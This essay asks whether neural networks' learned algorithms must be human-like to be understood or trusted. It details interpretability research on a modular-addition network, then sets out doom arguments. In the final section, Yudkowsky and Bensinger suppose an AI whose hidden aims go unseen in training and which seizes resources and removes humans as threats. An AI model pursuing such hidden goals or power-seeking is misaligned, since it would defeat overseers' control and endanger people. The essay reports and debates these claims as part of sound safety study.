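# Must learned algorithms resemble human thinking to be understood and trusted?

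## The question and the terms it turns on

A learned algorithm is the procedure a trained neural network uses to get from its input to its output. Engineers choose the network's design and training examples, but they don't write the procedure. Training produces it, so anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers has to work that out afterwards. Researchers disagree about how closely such procedures resemble human thinking, and about whether people can understand or safely rely on a system that solves problems in ways no person would.

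Much of the disagreement goes back to a very small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to do modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. It gave correct answers even for sums that were not in its training data. The researchers found that it turns each number into sines and cosines and combines these with trigonometric identities, without counting or carrying. An OpenAI team had earlier found that a similar network arranged its numbers in a circle, and Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes the team's leader, Alethea Power, telling an audience, "This is weird." Nanda told the magazine that the method makes a lot of sense for something built out of linear algebra.

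### Training, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in one layer after another, and produces numbers that people read as an answer. A simple extra step between layers keeps the calculation from collapsing into a single multiplication. The multipliers are called weights. Before training they are random, so the answers are worthless. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the gap between the network's answers and the right ones (called the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. The addition network worked with the numbers from 0 to 112, which make 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, going through them 40,000 times, and kept the rest for testing.

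Nobody tells the network how to add. The loss depends only on the answers. Engineers often include a penalty on large weights, which favours some procedures over others, but neither the loss nor the penalty depends on how a person would do the sum.

The weights do not change after training stops. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they differ between 3 + 5 and 60 + 70 even though the weights are the same. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations through a series of steps to produce an output. They write that developers need only design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

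This ignorance is odd, because nothing is hidden. A researcher can print every weight and activation to as many decimal places as she likes. But the weights have no names to indicate what they do, whereas a programmer who writes a line to add up a bill will usually name the result "total". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to the common observation that many algorithms can accomplish any given task, so good performance doesn't reveal which one a network uses. A system that answers 15 to 8 + 7 may have counted up from eight, recalled the answer from a stored table, or done something else.

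Errors reveal more about the method being used. A stored table fails on any sum missing from it, and a pupil who forgets to carry a one from the units column is wrong by exactly ten. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to study a network's behaviour carefully, especially edge cases and failures, as well as its internals. Research on the internals, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the network's learned algorithm from its parts. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers usually break the network into simpler parts, hypothesise what each part does, and then test the hypotheses.

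### Representations and features

Researchers hope to find representations among the activations, meaning patterns that carry information the network uses. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) explained the idea of representation with numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but not in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of two. Multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals. Each representation makes some information explicit and leaves other information less obvious, so that it may be hard to recover.

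A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. If a layer computes 500 activations, they are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the more strongly the input has the property, the further the point lies in that direction. Early work on image networks suggested that single units represented properties such as red or vertical edges. Many researchers now think that features in larger networks share units, and that each feature has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others.

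Williams and colleagues justifiably complain that the field uses "feature" for both the internal pattern and the property it stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and the property the content. The distinction matters here because a network can be strange in either respect. It might represent something people have no concept of, or something familiar in an unfamiliar code. The addition network seems to use an unfamiliar code, because its inputs are ordinary whole numbers but it represents them as positions on circles.

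### Resemblance, understanding and safety

Writers on this subject often don't distinguish between whether a system resembles human thinking, whether people can understand it, and whether it is safe.

A system is human-like if it resembles human thinking at some stated level, and alien if it is built from concepts or steps that people do not use. Calling a system alien does not mean that it is hostile or impossible to understand, since either claim would need its own evidence.

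A procedure is human-understandable if a person could grasp it given a good explanation and enough time, even if no one grasps it now. Sharkey and colleagues offer a practical test of understanding, which doesn't depend on whether a network's mechanisms feel familiar. Someone understands how a network makes its decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful, such as control it more precisely.

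A safe system does no serious harm in use, even in circumstances nobody tested. People can trust a dangerous system or distrust a harmless one, so we need to determine when trust is justified.

Everyday cases show that something can have one of these properties without another. Computers add in binary, which hardly any person does, yet engineers understand how they do it. Other people think like humans, but Sharkey and colleagues concede in a footnote that science lacks a mechanistic understanding of how a person produces text. An engineer can understand every part of a landmine without making it any safer to step on. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, judging it by its effects on patients.

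Some hold that resemblance is necessary for understanding. They argue that people explain things in the concepts they have, so they could not make sense of a procedure built from other concepts. A single alien procedure that somebody has fully understood would refute this claim as stated, which is a large part of why the addition network is interesting. Sharkey and colleagues, who write of the "potentially alien cognition" of AI models, cite that network as a case in which researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. The example gives each side some support, because the researchers did understand the method, but only after they had discovered it.

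A different claim is that learned systems must resemble human thinking to be safe. People get along largely by imagining what they would do in the other person's place, and this stops working when the other's mind works differently. But people rely on bridges and binary computers without empathizing with them, so a defender of the claim has to explain why learned systems differ. The natural reply is that bridges and binary computers are narrow and people designed how they work, whereas a learned system may be very general and nobody designed how it works.

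Another claim is that resemblance is sufficient, because people would already understand a machine that thinks as they do, or could count on it to want roughly what they want. Both versions are doubtful even for human beings, whose inner workings remain obscure and who regularly harm each other. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argues that language models have human-like cognition, including human quirks and biases, but says that this alone does not strongly entail that advanced AI will be aligned, meaning that its aims will fit with those of people.

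Finally, resemblance may be irrelevant to both understanding and safety. Even if resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for either, it could still make a system quicker to understand or its failures easier to foresee. Anyone who claims that resemblance is irrelevant has to rule out this kind of help too.

### Marr's three levels

All four claims depend on the word "resemblance", which means little until someone specifies the level at which two systems resemble each other. Marr distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any information-processing machine, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

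The top level describes what the machine computes and why. The cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying something and returning it should come to zero. Marr says that these four conditions define addition, but they are slightly too weak, because modular addition also meets them. For example, a register whose total went back to zero at 113 would satisfy all four. The definition also needs a condition that totals never wrap round.

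The middle level covers how the machine represents the numbers and what algorithm it uses to get from the prices to the total. A typical register represents numbers in decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first, and carries when a column comes to more than nine. The bottom level is the physical parts, whether cogs or wires and transistors.

A shopkeeper who adds up the bill on paper, carrying digits as she learned to at school, computes the same thing as the register by the same steps, but in completely different materials. (Marr's own comparison was with a child.) Her colleague, given items at £2.99 and £4.99, adds £3 and £5 and takes off 2p. He has the same kind of brain as she does and reaches the same total, £7.98, but by different steps.

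| Pair | What they compute | Steps and representations | Physical parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper who carries; decimal cash register | same | same | different |
| Shopkeeper who carries; shopkeeper who rounds and corrects | same | different | same |
| Person doing clock arithmetic; the addition network | same | in dispute | different |

Marr held that the levels are only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each. A match at one level is therefore weak evidence of a match at another. Sharkey and colleagues warn against inferring that language models produce text the way humans do because the text closely resembles human writing. It is equally unsound to infer that a machine takes steps no human would take because it runs on silicon instead of cells. The two shopkeepers also add by different steps, so there is no single human way of adding for a machine to match.

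Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's levels are different ways of analysing the same mechanism, not larger and smaller pieces of it. Williams and colleagues argue that a mechanism can also be described more coarsely or more finely, that no single description is the uniquely real one, and that the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to do. So even a question about steps alone can have two answers. The addition network's steps sound like a primary school lesson when described as turning a clock hand by one amount and then by another, but not when described as multiplying sines by cosines.

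The relevant level depends on the claim. Safety ultimately depends on what a system does across all the inputs it may receive, which belongs to the top level, although knowing the steps may be the only way to predict its behaviour on untested inputs. Understanding a learned algorithm is mainly a matter of understanding its steps. Someone can consistently hold that a network computes something entirely ordinary through alien steps.

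### Where the argument arose

The argument took shape on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people who worry about advanced AI post essays and debate them. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) gave the first full account of the addition network in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, posted in August of that year, before the conference paper. They offered it as evidence that people can reverse-engineer and understand the algorithms that neural networks learn. In the introduction, they nevertheless expressed surprise at the trigonometry with a question mark and an exclamation mark. In a later review of the post, Nanda called the algorithm unexpected but thought that readers took too much interest in it. He valued the work mainly as proof that this kind of analysis is possible. Others doubted that the algorithm was very surprising. *Short Remark on the (subjective)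 mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition modulo 113 algorithm* (2023), a post that followed an exchange on Twitter, argued that the method is mathematically natural given the form in which the numbers enter the network.

In the same period, people were also arguing about AI minds in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to end humanity, holds that human minds are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. After he made his case on a podcast, critics wrote long replies, among them Cannell and Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Researchers who studied small networks had an algorithm they could check against the weights, but only for a toy task. The people arguing about minds in general were discussing far more capable systems, but had no comparable account of what went on inside them.

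There are four main positions in this debate. The first is that people cannot safely trust learned systems because they think in alien ways, since training rewards right answers without requiring systems to reach them through human concepts. The opposite position is that learned systems come to resemble human minds because they learn from the same world and, in the case of language models, from human writing. Cannell compares training on the internet to distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Defenders of the parity argument say that nobody would recognise thinking from a description of the brain's parts either, so anyone who rejects networks for their strange workings would have to reject people too. Others hold that people can still understand an unfamiliar algorithm, and that it may seem less strange once they study it. *A Geometric Calculator*, from the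 interpretability research company Goodfire, says that storing a number as a set of circles probably seems an alien solution, but that mathematicians have long had a name for it, Fourier decomposition.

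## How a small network adds numbers modulo 113, and whether its method is strange

Modulo 113, the sum of 60 and 70 is 17, because 130 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 17. A person would probably work out 130 and subtract 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied instead represents each number as a position on each of several circles, combines the positions, and scores every possible answer from 0 to 112, with no step that computes 130. It outputs the number with the highest score.

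### Putting numbers on circles

The network receives the number 60 as a list of 113 entries, called a one-hot code, with a 1 in the place that stands for 60 and a 0 everywhere else. Nothing in the code indicates that 60 is next to 61 or twice 30, so the network has to learn such relations from the training examples.

The first layer converts each list into 128 activations. Multiplying a one-hot list by a grid of weights picks out one row of the grid, so the layer works as a lookup table that training can fill with any values. In the trained network, the values are nearly all built from sines and cosines. For a number a, the table supplies cos wa and sin wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

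The frequency determines how far the point moves when the number goes up by one. At frequency 1, the point moves 1/113 of a turn, so the numbers sit in order, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. At frequency 14, it moves 14/113 of a turn. This puts 0 and 1 well apart but 0 and 8 next to each other, because eight steps add up to 112/113 of a turn.

The trigonometry is therefore less impressive than it sounds. At this stage the network looks up sines instead of calculating them, since it only needs 113 values for each frequency.

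### Combining the positions and scoring the answers

To find the position of a + b, the network needs the cosine and sine of w(a + b). Two identities from school trigonometry give them:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Wrapping around at 113 doesn't require a separate step. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so 130 and 17 have the same position.

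The network then scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The output weights can store cos wc and sin wc as constants, so the step needs only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, which every layer does anyway.

The difficult part is multiplying cos wa by cos wb, because both factors change with the input. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models, and it can do this multiplication in two places. The first is its attention layer, which mixes information from the two inputs in proportions that also depend on the inputs. Taking a varying proportion of a varying quantity multiplies the two. The second is a layer of 512 neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and replaces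 a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues concluded that both places contribute. Two of the four attention units form products, and the other two mainly amplify the signal.

The method can be worked by hand modulo 7, where 5 + 4 is 9, which wraps around to 2. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next, so 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22. The second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43), or about 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2. The scores are as follows, with a second frequency added for comparison.

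| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With two, it scores 1.60 higher, because numbers that are close together on one circle are further apart on the other. Adding frequency 3, the only other one available modulo 7, would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of exactly −0.5.

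Modulo 113 the neighbours are much closer. At frequency 1 the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.9985, a margin of about 0.0015. The network would still pick the right answer, but training also rewards confidence. To make the right answer even three times as likely as either of its neighbours, the network would have to multiply all its scores by roughly 700, which the penalty on large weights discourages.

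No other single frequency does better. At frequency 14, the wrong answers with the highest scores are the numbers 8 away from the right answer, which score 0.998, and those 16 away, which score 0.994. Frequency 35 gives the numbers 8 away a score of −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules them out. The numbers 16 away still score high at frequency 35, but adding frequency 52 lowers their total. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

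### The evidence from inside the network

Correct answers alone couldn't show that the network works this way, so Nanda and colleagues looked at the weights. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and a lookup table filled without regard to circles should contain all of them at similar strength. The network's table contained six, and the later layers made real use of five of those.

The same five frequencies appear in the weights leading from the neurons to the scores. These weights reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The neurons' activations along those directions closely match cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), which account for 93% to 98% of the variation there. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely follow a single frequency.

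A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its output, so the researchers also altered the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Blocking the ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 or so expected from random guessing. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. This last result is the most persuasive, because deleting everything outside the account should have increased the loss if the account had left out something the network relied on.

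Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. Networks with two layers and networks that added modulo 53 or 109 also used the method. Every network the researchers trained with the penalty on large weights used some version of it if the network learned to answer unseen sums.

The penalty seems to be a large part of the reason. By about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training sums but did very badly on the rest. The circular method developed over the next 8,000 passes, while performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Only then did the memorised answers fade and the network start getting unseen sums right. Researchers call this late and sudden improvement grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' account, the circular method needs smaller weights than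 a memorised table, so the penalty gradually favours it. Networks trained without the penalty, or some substitute for it, went on memorising.

### Clocks and pizzas

The circles are well established, but researchers soon disagreed about what the network does with them. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called the method described so far the clock algorithm, because it adds angles the way an hour hand does. They then trained similar networks to add modulo 59, but with an attention layer that always mixed its inputs in the same proportions. These networks still learned to add, even though such a layer can't multiply one input by the other.

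They added by averaging positions on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints between 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 12 and 5 all lie on one straight line through the centre, and each pair adds up to 5 on the dial. The midpoints between 6 and 11, 7 and 10, and 8 and 9, which also make 5 after wrapping, lie on the same line on the far side of the centre. Each sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions around the lines look like slices, so the method is called the pizza algorithm. The network finds the right slice using absolute values rather than products, and neurons that replace negatives with zero can compute absolute values easily.

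The score for an answer c becomes |cos (w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c). This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that weakens the method because it shrinks as the two inputs get farther apart on the circle. If the inputs are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. On the dial, for example, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers but the same midpoint. In the modulo 7 example, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90 because 5 and 4 are neighbours, while the right answer to 5 + 1 scores only 0.22 because 5 and 1 are nearly opposite.

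Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by stripping a trained network down to one circle. The stripped-down network got 32.8% of sums right, and none right when the inputs differed by certain amounts. The pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The complete network makes no mistakes, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

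By adjusting how freely the attention proportions could vary, the researchers could move networks from the pizza method to the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Networks on both sides gave perfect answers. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The researchers left those methods for later work, so the explanation based on circles covers a minority of the networks in that study.

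### What the neurons contribute

Neither account explained how the neurons turn a midpoint into a score. Researchers had checked that layer's inputs and outputs by running every possible input through it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for the pizza networks in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to add up the areas of thin rectangles that fill it. In their account, each neuron supplies one rectangle. The curve depends on a, b and c, and the exact area under it is two-thirds of cos w(a + b − c), which is the score the network needs, apart from the factor for the distance between the inputs.

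The rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5% in the network they studied most closely. They trained 150 others to see whether the result was typical. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron used the same frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires, and in most of those the errors were below 10%. Another 27 had a few neurons that didn't fit this pattern.

As a stricter test of their understanding, Yip and colleagues also tried to put an upper limit on the layer's error from the weights alone, without trying every input. The limits they found were 48% to 70%, far above the real errors. They take this gap as a sign that they still don't fully understand why the approximation is as good as it is.

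They also found that their pizza network's scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, which complicates the distinction between clocks and pizzas. This happened because most neurons carried a fainter signal at twice their main frequency. The signal adds to the right answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite and subtracts from it when they are close together, which evens out the pizza's uneven scores. So a good fit to the clock formula at the output, which was part of the original evidence, can't establish that a network adds angles.

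### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks using the clock and pizza methods differ only superficially, and that these networks and simpler ones without attention all use the same abstract algorithm. If small changes to a network's design instead produced fundamentally different algorithms for the same sum, studying one network might reveal little about the next.

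Their model is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders, which lets a hard question about the number be split into easier ones about each remainder. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first fact limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10.

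This can't work exactly modulo 113, because 113 is prime and has no smaller factor except 1. McCracken and colleagues say the networks do it approximately. On the circle for frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so a neuron tuned to that frequency responds to a group such as 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, and most strongly to 17, in the middle. They call such a group an approximate coset (a coset is a group of numbers that share a remainder). Another frequency picks out a different group that also contains 17. With enough frequencies, 17 is the only number in all the groups.

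Unlike the earlier accounts, this one implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so each hundredfold increase in the modulus should add the same number of frequencies. When the researchers varied the modulus over several orders of magnitude, the counts for clocks, pizzas and plain networks closely followed logarithmic curves. One-frequency solutions appeared only at the extremes of the training settings.

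Whether this makes clock and pizza the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their plan to a standard method for searching a network of connections, which keeps the same name even when programmers implement it with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves open that the implementations may differ. If a plan is described vaguely enough, a shopkeeper who adds by carrying and one who rounds and then corrects also share a plan.

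In December 2025, some of the same researchers went further and concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues). Their paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compares the signals arriving at the neurons in the two kinds of network, including trained networks downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection. If a clock network had already added the angles by that point, the signals for one frequency should form a ring. In a pizza network they should fill a disc, because midpoints fall inside the circle. The signals filled a disc in both kinds of network.

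The proof behind this assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b, and that a and b play symmetrical roles. Under those assumptions, the signals must form either a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and a clock's ring is impossible. The result depends on whether real neurons fit the assumptions. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons with formulas that include products of the two waves, but the later group finds that sums describe the first layer better and that products matter only in deeper layers.

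That disagreement is still open. A shared disc doesn't obviously explain another difference between Zhong and colleagues' two networks. In the pizza network, a small change to the first input affected the scores in almost the same way as a small change to the second (99% similarity), but in the clock network the similarity was only 33%. The December paper also establishes its equivalence only under certain conditions on how the network represents its inputs, so the equivalence may not cover every network that doesn't use circles.

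None of this contradicts the broad picture, in which the network represents numbers as positions on circles at a few frequencies and combines them so that the right answer scores highest. But the step that gave the clock its name is in doubt. If the December paper is right, then for nearly three years researchers misdescribed a central step of even the most carefully studied learned algorithm in the field.

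### Is the method natural?

Becker-Kahn, who wrote the 2023 post on the method's naturalness, thinks the sines and cosines seem bizarre only to people who forget how the network receives its inputs. It receives two lists, each with a single 1 in it, and has to produce a third list with a 1 in the right place. Turning the inputs into waves would be oddly roundabout if the network received 60 and 70 as quantities.

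The operation that does this is called convolution. It multiplies every entry in one list by every entry in the other and puts each product in the place given by the sum of their positions. If one list has a 1 at position 5, the other has a 1 at position 4, and both have zeros elsewhere, the only non-zero result goes to position 9, or to position 2 if there are seven places and they wrap round. One reader of the post suggested thinking of the lists as the digits of long numbers. A 1 followed by five zeros, multiplied by a 1 followed by four zeros, is a 1 followed by nine zeros. Adding positions therefore amounts to long multiplication, for which computer scientists have a well-known fast method that uses sines and cosines.

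They use it because the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list as a combination of waves, simplifies convolution. Once two lists are written as waves, they can be convolved by multiplying matching entries, without comparing every entry with every other. According to Becker-Kahn, this is essentially the only change of coordinates that simplifies all convolutions at once. It's the obvious way for a system that mostly multiplies by tables of weights to do the task.

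Other forum users weren't fully persuaded. One complained that the explanation had arrived nine and a half months after the discovery, and said that predicting the algorithm beforehand would have been more impressive. The complaint has some force, since almost any result can look inevitable in hindsight. But people reported that one researcher had roughly predicted the method, and that someone else had come up with it independently when asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. The critic later accepted that finding a perspective that makes a result look natural is progress too.

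A more serious objection is that the argument also applies to ordinary addition, which does not wrap but is still a convolution when the inputs are one-hot. If convolution were the whole explanation, a network trained on ordinary addition should also use waves. The objector guessed that it would instead learn to place the numbers along a line. This puzzled Becker-Kahn, because addition that never reaches the modulus is indistinguishable from ordinary addition. The objector replied that the deciding factor is whether any training examples wrap.

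The objector seems to be right that wrapping matters. Without it, a network can use an easier method. It can store each number as its own size, add the two sizes, and give each answer c the score 2c(a + b) − c², which is highest when c = a + b. This never requires multiplying one input by the other. The method doesn't work with wrapping, because 112 and 0 are then neighbours and no straight line can put them side by side. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition, and it learned the digits of the answer one after another, in separate bursts. But that network received its numbers digit by digit, so the result doesn't settle what a network with one-hot inputs would do.

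Someone else defended the method by arguing that people already know it. Teachers explain modular arithmetic with clocks, and a network that stores the coordinates of an hour hand and turns the hand by a and then by b is doing what the teacher describes. The defender admitted that the last step is different, because a pupil looks at where the hand points while the network compares every possible answer. The extra frequencies are hands that turn at other speeds and help separate the right answer from near misses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets the algorithm in much the same way, as conceptually representing numbers as rotations and combining them, with sines and cosines carrying this out.

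This appealing defence depends on the clock account being correct. If the networks instead average two points and find the nearest line, they arrange numbers in a circle as a classroom clock does, but they don't add by moving around it. A teacher would explain that ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock by moving the hand forward three hours, not by finding the midpoint between 10 and 3.

### What "strange" can mean

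Sometimes an algorithm looks strange only because of how researchers analyze it. Researchers who examined networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found every frequency present and no obvious pattern, which suggested that multiplication used a different and less interpretable algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the researchers' use of waves suited to addition. The paper instead used the equivalent waves for multiplication and found that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 used only a few frequencies, with neurons that fell into tidy groups.

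The network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The first power is 3, the third is 27, which wraps to 6, and the fourth is 81, which wraps to 4. We can therefore multiply 3 by 6 by adding their exponents, 1 and 3, to get 4, and the fourth power is 4. The ordinary product, 18, also wraps to 4. The network can use its circles to add the exponents.

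The multiplication network stayed the same when the researchers described it differently. If "strange" means that a method surprises people or looks messy to them, then it depends on what they know and which tools they used. The same weights can seem strange to one researcher and familiar to another, so this kind of strangeness is poor evidence about the network. It is still a practical obstacle, because somebody has to find a description that makes the method clear, and there is no guarantee that every network has one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which looks for a method that would cover a wider family of operations, describes Fourier transforms as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

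"Strange" can also mean that the network's steps differ from those a person would take, which remains true from any viewpoint. The network adds 60 and 70 modulo 113 by comparing 113 candidate answers on five circles, and a person does not. Some of these differences affect which sums are hard. Someone adding hours on a clock face finds 1 + 7 about as easy as 1 + 4, but a network that used the pizza algorithm with a single circle could not do 1 + 7 at all. Knowing the Fourier transform makes that failure easy to predict, but a person would not make the same mistake.

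## The case that learned systems think in alien ways

The addition network does a familiar task by steps that people don't take. Some writers believe that language models do the same on a much larger scale, and that this is a reason to fear them. The best-known statement of this view is *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match or beat people at most intellectual work.

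In item 32, Yudkowsky argues that a language model can learn only so much from human writing because "words only trace our real thoughts." Someone may write, for example, that she took the early train to be on the safe side. The sentence leaves out how she weighed a missed meeting against an hour's sleep, and since no dataset contains that thinking, a network can't copy it. Yudkowsky concludes that it is hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words. The exception would be a system clever enough to figure out the people behind the words, but he thinks such a system would no longer really be imitating human thought.

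Yudkowsky goes further in item 33, where he says that an AI's thoughts do not consist of human concepts and that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He said nobody knew what it was thinking, partly because nobody could read its weights, and partly because the contents were very likely so alien that they wouldn't translate well into human thinking even if people could see them. He is claiming both that AI doesn't think like humans and that this makes it hard to understand, but he gives no separate evidence for either claim in that item.

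Specialists at least agree that the weights are hard to read. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the online supplement to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had solved the problem. Researchers at the leading AI companies publicly denied it.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some enormously ambitious goal, such as running a human brain on a computer at high speed. He thinks carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, because gathering resources and removing threats helps with nearly any ambitious goal, and people both use resources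 and pose a threat.

This sounds wrong, he says, because humans made nearly every impressive plan we have seen, and humans have very similar values and ways of thinking. The range of plans that AI systems might produce, and the odds of each, are different. He attributes the difference to a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain, which raising an AI like a child would not reproduce alone.

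People both outside and inside the AI companies now make this case. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with the online supplement answering readers' questions. In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He argues that companies grow AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step with vast computing power. Because this process is so different from the one that produced human intelligence, he says, people can't assume that AI follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would. This is more cautious than item 33, because Pachocki claims only that researchers can't fully describe what the whole system does, not that the concepts inside a model are untranslatable.

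These writers emphasise different things, but their reasoning has a common outline:

1. Training selects for good performance, whatever method produces it.
2. Many methods perform equally well on the training examples.
3. Few of those methods are human ones.
4. A system that uses an unfamiliar method may have unfamiliar aims, which its good behaviour in training would not reveal.

### Which methods does training favour?

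Almost everyone accepts that training selects for performance, and different methods can perform equally well. In the addition networks, both the clock-like and pizza-like methods gave perfect answers.

It is much harder to show that few of the available methods are human. Even if alien methods outnumber human ones by a trillion to one, training might favour the human ones by more than that. Quintin Pope, who also wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky's podcast appearance, raised this objection to a draft of Bensinger's argument on Twitter. He called Bensinger's intuition about stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in training, "wildly wrong". He said the procedure is nothing like picking at random from all the weight settings that give a low loss, and cited a study of toy networks in which the good solutions that training reached lay in broad, connected regions.

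Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the study might be wrong and that, even if it was right, it only showed that the sampling favours broad regions. He thought Bensinger had never meant that every solution was equally likely. Another participant said that gradient descent gives results quite like those of drawing random weights repeatedly until a network has a low loss.

Random weights do not produce random behaviour, so that supports Bensinger less than it may seem to. With two fair dice, a total of 7 comes up six times as often as a total of 2, because more combinations produce it. In the same way, far more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than any particular complicated behaviour. The participants mostly agreed that training has some bias of this kind towards simplicity, so their disagreement over the word "random" settled very little.

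Pope then made the better point that one can describe any learning process, including a child's, as random sampling with some bias. Anyone arguing for doom therefore has to say what the bias of network training is and how it differs from the human one. One reader asked why any difference wasn't enough. Pope answered that people's biases also differ without putting everyone irreconcilably at odds, and that training on human writing gives networks some human-like biases.

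Kokotajlo suggested that Bensinger restate the argument. In this version, the range of plans people draw on has all sorts of unusual properties that come from human biology and culture. Large networks will lack these sources, so their plans will differ from ours much more than any two people's plans differ from each other. Kokotajlo acknowledged that training on human writing was a "ray of hope" but wanted someone to argue for it carefully, and he placed the burden of proof on those who say things will probably be fine. Pope expected a full review to find evidence on both sides, with a small or moderate advantage for the view that brains and networks come to share biases, and unclear implications for safety.

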